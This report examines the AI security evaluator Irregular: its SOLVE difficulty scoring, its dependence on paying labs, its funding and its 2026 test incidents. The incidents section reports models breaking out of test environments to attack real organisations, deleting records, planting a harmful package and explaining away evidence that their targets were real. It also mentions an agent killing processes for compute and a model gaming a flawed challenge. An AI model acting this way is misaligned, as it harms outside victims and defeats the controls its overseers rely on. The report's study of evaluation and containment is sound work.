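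A judge who knows the solution answers set questions about four components: reading the code, finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit, and any specialist knowledge needed, such as cryptography. Each component gets a score from 0 to 10. A flaw in 50,000 lines of code, for example, scores higher for reading than one in 50 lines. A formula then combines the four scores into a total close to that of the hardest component. Challenges with totals below 4 are easy (a newcomer to security research could solve them), 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 hard, and 9 or above expert. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic gave rough working times of under three hours for easy challenges, three to five hours for medium ones, and much longer for hard ones.

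The arithmetic is easiest to follow in SOLVE+, the 2026 extension, which covers complete attacks and adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people and planning to the skills scored. Judges split an attack into steps and score five skills in each, leaving planning for later. They then combine the scores:

step score = ln(e^a + e^b + … − (n − 1))

Here a, b and so on are the skill scores, n is the number of skills, and ln is the natural logarithm. Since e^0 is 1, a skill that the step doesn't need would still add 1 to the sum, and subtracting n − 1 cancels this out.

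For example, a step might score 3.0 for writing an exploit, 1.9 for staying hidden and 0 for the other three skills. The sum is then 20.1 + 6.7 + 3, or 29.8. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, whose natural logarithm is about 3.2. The need to stay hidden raises the score by only 0.2, because each extra point on the scale represents a much larger jump in difficulty than the one before.

The same formula combines the steps, and the judges then add a fifth of the planning score. Irregular applied this to a ten-step spying operation modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious file, copies whatever is within reach and decides whether the victim is worth more effort. If so, the attacker sets up hidden, lasting access and steals passwords to enter a second computer. Entering the second computer is the hardest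 step, at 3.4, and the next hardest scores 3.0, so every step falls in the easy band. Together the steps come to about 4.6. Planning scored 4.2, which adds 0.84 for a total of 5.4. That makes the whole operation medium, so an attacker who could manage any one step might still fail to carry out all ten.

To check the original SOLVE, Pattern Labs scored 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team did so (both on a logarithmic scale). The fit is good, but the sample is small and Pattern Labs chose the challenges itself. It also doesn't describe any step to keep its judges from knowing the results. Pattern Labs also found that SOLVE predicted the results only about as well as the organisers' own difficulty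 labels. SOLVE's main advantages over those labels are that it shows where the difficulty lies and allows comparison between competitions.

Irregular acknowledges that experts may disagree on a SOLVE score, and that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. It also acknowledges that the first version didn't cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) or simulated attacks on networks. Yet Anthropic sorted challenges of both kinds into SOLVE's difficulty bands in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, published the same month, and called network challenges a key indicator of catastrophic risk. So the difficulty labels were least reliable on some of the tests that mattered most to Anthropic. SOLVE+, which covers part of what was missing, came out more than a year later.

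Anthropic's own card confirms that the company uses SOLVE. The evidence that the British government uses it is weaker, since the claim comes from Irregular's press release and from Sequoia, which has invested in Irregular. The claim is still plausible. CTech lists the British government as a client, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which would be the most likely user, runs its own cyber tests on new models.

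### Independence from the labs

Irregular earns most of its money from companies whose models it tests. Nevo told Ynetnews that fewer than 20 organisations in the world currently care about the problems it works on, so each customer matters a great deal. A lab that disliked a result could leave it out of the system card or hire another evaluator next time. Even an honest evaluator that depends on a few customers may choose the gentler of two defensible readings.

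In the Sequoia interview, Lahav said Irregular works inside the labs because they build the most advanced models and so run into new security problems first. Working closely with them, he said, lets Irregular see what is coming 6, 12 or 24 months ahead and have defences ready when ordinary companies need them. He also argued that adding defences too early would hold back useful technology, so good measurements should come first.

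These are good reasons to want early access, but they don't address payment. An evaluator can have early access without being paid by the lab, at least if someone else funds its work. OpenAI also gave early access to o3 and o4-mini to the American and British governments' AI institutes, which don't depend on selling evaluations to labs.

The objection matters more for some jobs than for others. The third-party assessments section of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet card covers the two government institutes and mentions METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models. Pattern Labs appears elsewhere in the card, as a partner in developing the challenges. Google DeepMind also ran the tests itself, using its own software as well as the firm's. In both cases Pattern Labs was closer to a supplier, so the quality of its challenges matters most. One of the Claude challenges had a flaw that let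 the model find the flag in a file without exploiting the intended weakness. The more serious failures of 2026 also involved models getting around the limits of a test. OpenAI, by contrast, listed Pattern Labs among its third-party assessors and reported the firm's judgement of the risk, so the firm's independence matters much more there.

Outsiders can check some of this work, because the method behind SOLVE and the numbers of challenges that o3 and o4-mini solved are public. In its account of that test, OpenAI reported that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular made the broader claim that the two models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". The test's 36 challenges support OpenAI's narrower claim better. Irregular's post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is even less precise, describing the model as "responsibly secure", which the tests didn't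 measure.

Keeping the challenges secret helps prevent models from learning the answers in training, but it also means outsiders can't repeat the tests. That makes it more important to know what influence the lab had over the published account. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The report still included the finding that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Irregular's post on o3 and o4-mini doesn't mention whether OpenAI reviewed the text or paid for the work.

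## The stated aim and how it has held up

### The founding argument

Lahav and Nevo have explained in several interviews why they thought the labs needed a company like theirs. Their reasons add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models will soon be powerful and able to act largely on their own.
2. Very few people understand both AI and advanced cyberattacks.
3. The labs that build the most advanced models meet new security problems first, but they are busy making the models more capable.
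4. So a specialist security laboratory should work with the labs and examine their models before release.

These interviews date from late 2025 and 2026, so the founders may have made the argument neater in hindsight. The closest document from the founding period is the RAND report that Lahav helped write, which deals with the theft of models rather than with what models might do on their own.

The prediction about powerful, autonomous models has held up well. In late 2025 Lahav told Sequoia Capital that he still slept easily, because models couldn't yet do "extreme harm", such as cutting whole cities off the electricity grid. In 2026, according to Anthropic, models in cyber evaluations worked on single tasks for 10 to 34 hours and broke into real companies' systems while doing so.

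It is harder to judge how rare the necessary expertise was. The founders' claim has some support from a customer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that outside partners offer more varied test environments than the lab could build alone. But Irregular went too far when it described itself to Ynetnews as the world's only security lab for AI. The British government's AI Security Institute also runs cyber evaluations, and Anthropic has its own team for them. Lahav also told Ynetnews that AI companies pay the best technologists hundreds of millions of dollars, so they could presumably hire more security experts if they wanted to.

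The founders cite distillation, the copying of models through their answers, as proof that they saw problems early. They say they warned of it before DeepSeek's success. The example fits the premise that labs meet new problems first, since OpenAI was the apparent victim. It supports the conclusion less well, because copying happens after a model's release and a test of the model's hacking skills wouldn't reveal it. A security laboratory could help a lab watch for suspicious customers, but that is a different job from examining models before release. According to Nevo, in late 2025 the labs were still asking how to block copying.

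The conclusion also assumes that the laboratory can contain the models while it tests them. Labs switch off some safeguards for cyber evaluations to measure what the model itself can do. This can make a model more dangerous during testing than after release, with little besides the test environment to contain it.

In the Ynetnews interview, Nevo compared the company to a canary in a coal mine and said that if something went wrong, Irregular was the place that would find it. He said failing to do so would be "a great miss for us".

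### The new name and the changing mission

The earliest descriptions of the company's purpose, in the 2024 grant entry and trademark application, are general. By February 2025, when Pattern Labs published SOLVE, its public work was about measuring how well AI models could hack.

The company described its aim in grander terms when it launched under its new name in September 2025. Lahav told Ynetnews that "we live in irregular times that require irregular companies". He expected the company to grow through its research, as the AI companies had in their early days, rather than through a product or sales, as other companies do. In the Sequoia interview he called the field "frontier AI security". He argued that ordinary security tends to react to attacks, but AI is changing so quickly that defenders have to prepare for attacks that don't exist yet.

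A year later, in 2026, Nevo told Globes that Irregular works with companies and governments "to ensure humans retain control over AI models when they behave unpredictably". The danger he described was the model's own behaviour, whereas the RAND report was concerned with people stealing models and the early tests with people using them to attack others.

Nevo made that statement after the first incidents had become public, but the concern is older. In late 2025 Lahav told Ynetnews about a company that had assigned an AI agent to cyber defence without giving it enough computing power. The agent shut down other processes to free some up, and the company's internal systems collapsed. Lahav didn't name the company, so nobody can check the story, but it describes the kind of behaviour that made news in 2026.

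Another of his stories changed in the retelling. He told Sequoia that in a simulated security task, one model decided it had done enough work and persuaded another to take a break with it. In the Ynetnews version, a powerful AI broke into a weaker one.

Nevo also told Globes that Irregular now helps labs train their models to be safer, which may matter more than the new wording. If the company tests a model it helped train, it is partly checking its own work, which adds to the conflict of interest created by the labs' payments. Nevo didn't say whether Irregular does both for the same models.

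### Funding and "the next Palo Alto"

Irregular raised its $80 million in two rounds. According to CTech, Sequoia invested $30 million in the first. A few weeks later it invested again in a round of about $50 million, together with Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures (the fund of former basketball player Omri Casspi) and several individuals. The individuals included Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the security company Wiz, and Ofir Ehrlich, chief executive of the technology company Eon. Lahav told Ynetnews that the rounds came too close together to announce separately. Globes, citing CNBC, puts the company's valuation at the time at $450 million.

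The founders didn't have to seek this funding. Dean Meyer of Sequoia said in the interview with Lahav that he had spent three months and sent 30 to 40 emails trying to meet him. Lahav told Ynetnews that he still wasn't sure how some of the investors had found the company.

Nevo told Ynetnews that there was an opportunity "to build the next Palo Alto", meaning Palo Alto Networks, one of the world's largest cybersecurity companies. When the interviewer asked whether Irregular was heading for a valuation of tens of billions of dollars, Lahav replied, "That is our desire." A company with fewer than 20 potential customers is unlikely to reach that valuation. Nevo answered that the problems that concerned 20 organisations then would concern 20,000 within a year or two.

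This ambition is compatible with the founding argument, and a wider customer base would also make Irregular less dependent on the labs it evaluates.

But the ambition gives the work for labs a second purpose. The founders argued that testing models before release was valuable in itself, and under the business plan it also helps Irregular learn what to sell to everyone else. If testing and product development compete for the time of 50 employees, investors who paid for rapid growth have a reason to prefer the products. Irregular also stands to earn most if models become both dangerous and widely used, so it has little commercial reason to advise a lab to hold one back. Lahav described the company to Ynetnews as "an enabling player" that would let every company use AI safely. There is no public evidence that Irregular has softened a finding or neglected a test for the sake of growth.

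On 23 September 2026 Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, more than three times the 2025 figure, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round wasn't final, and Irregular didn't respond to the newspaper's questions. By early December there was still no news that the round had closed, so the $1.5 billion is best treated as a price under discussion.

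Some of the investors also have ties to Irregular's customers. Thrive is a major investor in OpenAI, Sequoia has worked with OpenAI since 2021, and Google bought Rappaport's company, Wiz.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That case was separate from Irregular's tests, but it led Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test in one of Irregular's environments and broken into a real organisation's systems.

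Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), which made it public on 4 August. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular and disclosed it by 11 August. Google followed in mid-September. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) summarises Meta's findings and a Wall Street Journal report about Google.

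| Lab | Date of the tests | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | April 2026 onwards | Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company and deleted records | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | April 2026 onwards | Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it | Anthropic |
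| Anthropic | April 2026 onwards | An internal research model broke into a company's systems, then stopped | Anthropic |
| Google | May 2026 | A Gemini model reached systems at three companies | EconoTimes |
| Meta | Early July 2026 | An unreleased version of Muse Spark 1.1 got into a website and changed its database | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | Not given | A model broke into a website and used login details it found | OpenAI |

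In the Anthropic and OpenAI tests, the models were given capture-the-flag tasks and told they had no internet access, but the connection was open. For one test, Irregular also invented a target company whose name matched a real domain. Some models that had trouble reaching the simulated company found the real one and attacked it.

Nobody has published a total, and adding up the labs' disclosures could count the same victim several times, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that models from several customers were involved in the case of the matching name. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but it missed the January case. Anthropic found that case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

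Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, so even a low rate of break-ins matters. At one break-in per 20,000 simulations, ten rounds of 2,000 would produce one on average.

The companies agree that the internet connection should have been closed, but their explanations differ in emphasis. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner and wrote that both sides could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment. Irregular attributed the matching name to "human oversight". According to Globes, Irregular accepted partial responsibility for the open connection but pointed to a particular setup in its customers' software.

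On 3 November Lahav told Bloomberg that the isolation controls hadn't been set up for the tests, EconoTimes reports. He cited time pressure and said Irregular had fixed the problem the same day. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so the time pressure is plausible. But the fix came roughly six months after the first known break-in.

Anthropic also changed its mind about how much the models were to blame. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of training, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now thought they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

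The new assessment is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

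Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission. The research model had stopped once it concluded its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

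### Criticism and defence

Critics saw the incidents as a basic failure by a company that sells security. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, as saying this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's account and complained that outsiders couldn't verify any of it.

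Woodward pointed out that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: its staff made a mistake, the real domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would help mainly with the third. Registering each invented name before using it would have been simpler, and would have exposed any existing owner and kept anyone else from taking the name later.

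He also objected to the statement that Irregular had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. The customers are the labs, so the statement doesn't cover the outside organisations that the models attacked. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. That may be true of the cases involving the matching name, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. However, The Record wrongly reports that Irregular didn't say whether anyone had notified the victims. Irregular wrote in its post that they were notified.

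Irregular's defence of its monitoring is only partly convincing. It argues that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, and that the models usually strayed late in a run, after hundreds of steps. This explains why a reviewer might miss an attack on the wrong target. But in a test meant to have no internet access, any outside connection is a warning sign, whatever the model is doing. According to Globes, experts quoted by CNBC thought the coverage was too dramatic, since the models had instructions to look for weaknesses, but they too said that monitoring could have caught the connection in time.

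The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem that July, after deliberately giving models internet access to make a test more realistic. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour, which suggests that Irregular could have noticed its own problem much sooner.

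The founders see the incidents as evidence of the danger they set out to study. Irregular wrote that the incidents showed the need for rigorous testing, and Nevo told Globes that neither scientists nor the industry had the answers yet. He also said the company had lost no clients and its relationships with them had grown stronger. He spoke before Google's disclosure, but OpenAI had already said it would continue the partnership, and Anthropic had said it looked forward to more joint work.

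The models' behaviour supports the founders' warning about autonomous AI. It is weaker evidence of advanced hacking skill, because the targets were poorly protected and, in Anthropic's cases, basic techniques were enough. Irregular itself believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, so Nevo's claim that nobody had the answers doesn't excuse the open connection. Irregular also fell short of the standard Nevo had set in 2025, since Anthropic found the problem before Irregular did, after a disclosure by OpenAI.

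Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, Semafor reports. This removes the immediate danger, but by the company's own reasoning it also makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular has promised a white paper on when evaluators should allow access and how to control it, but by 3 November it hadn't announced a publication date.
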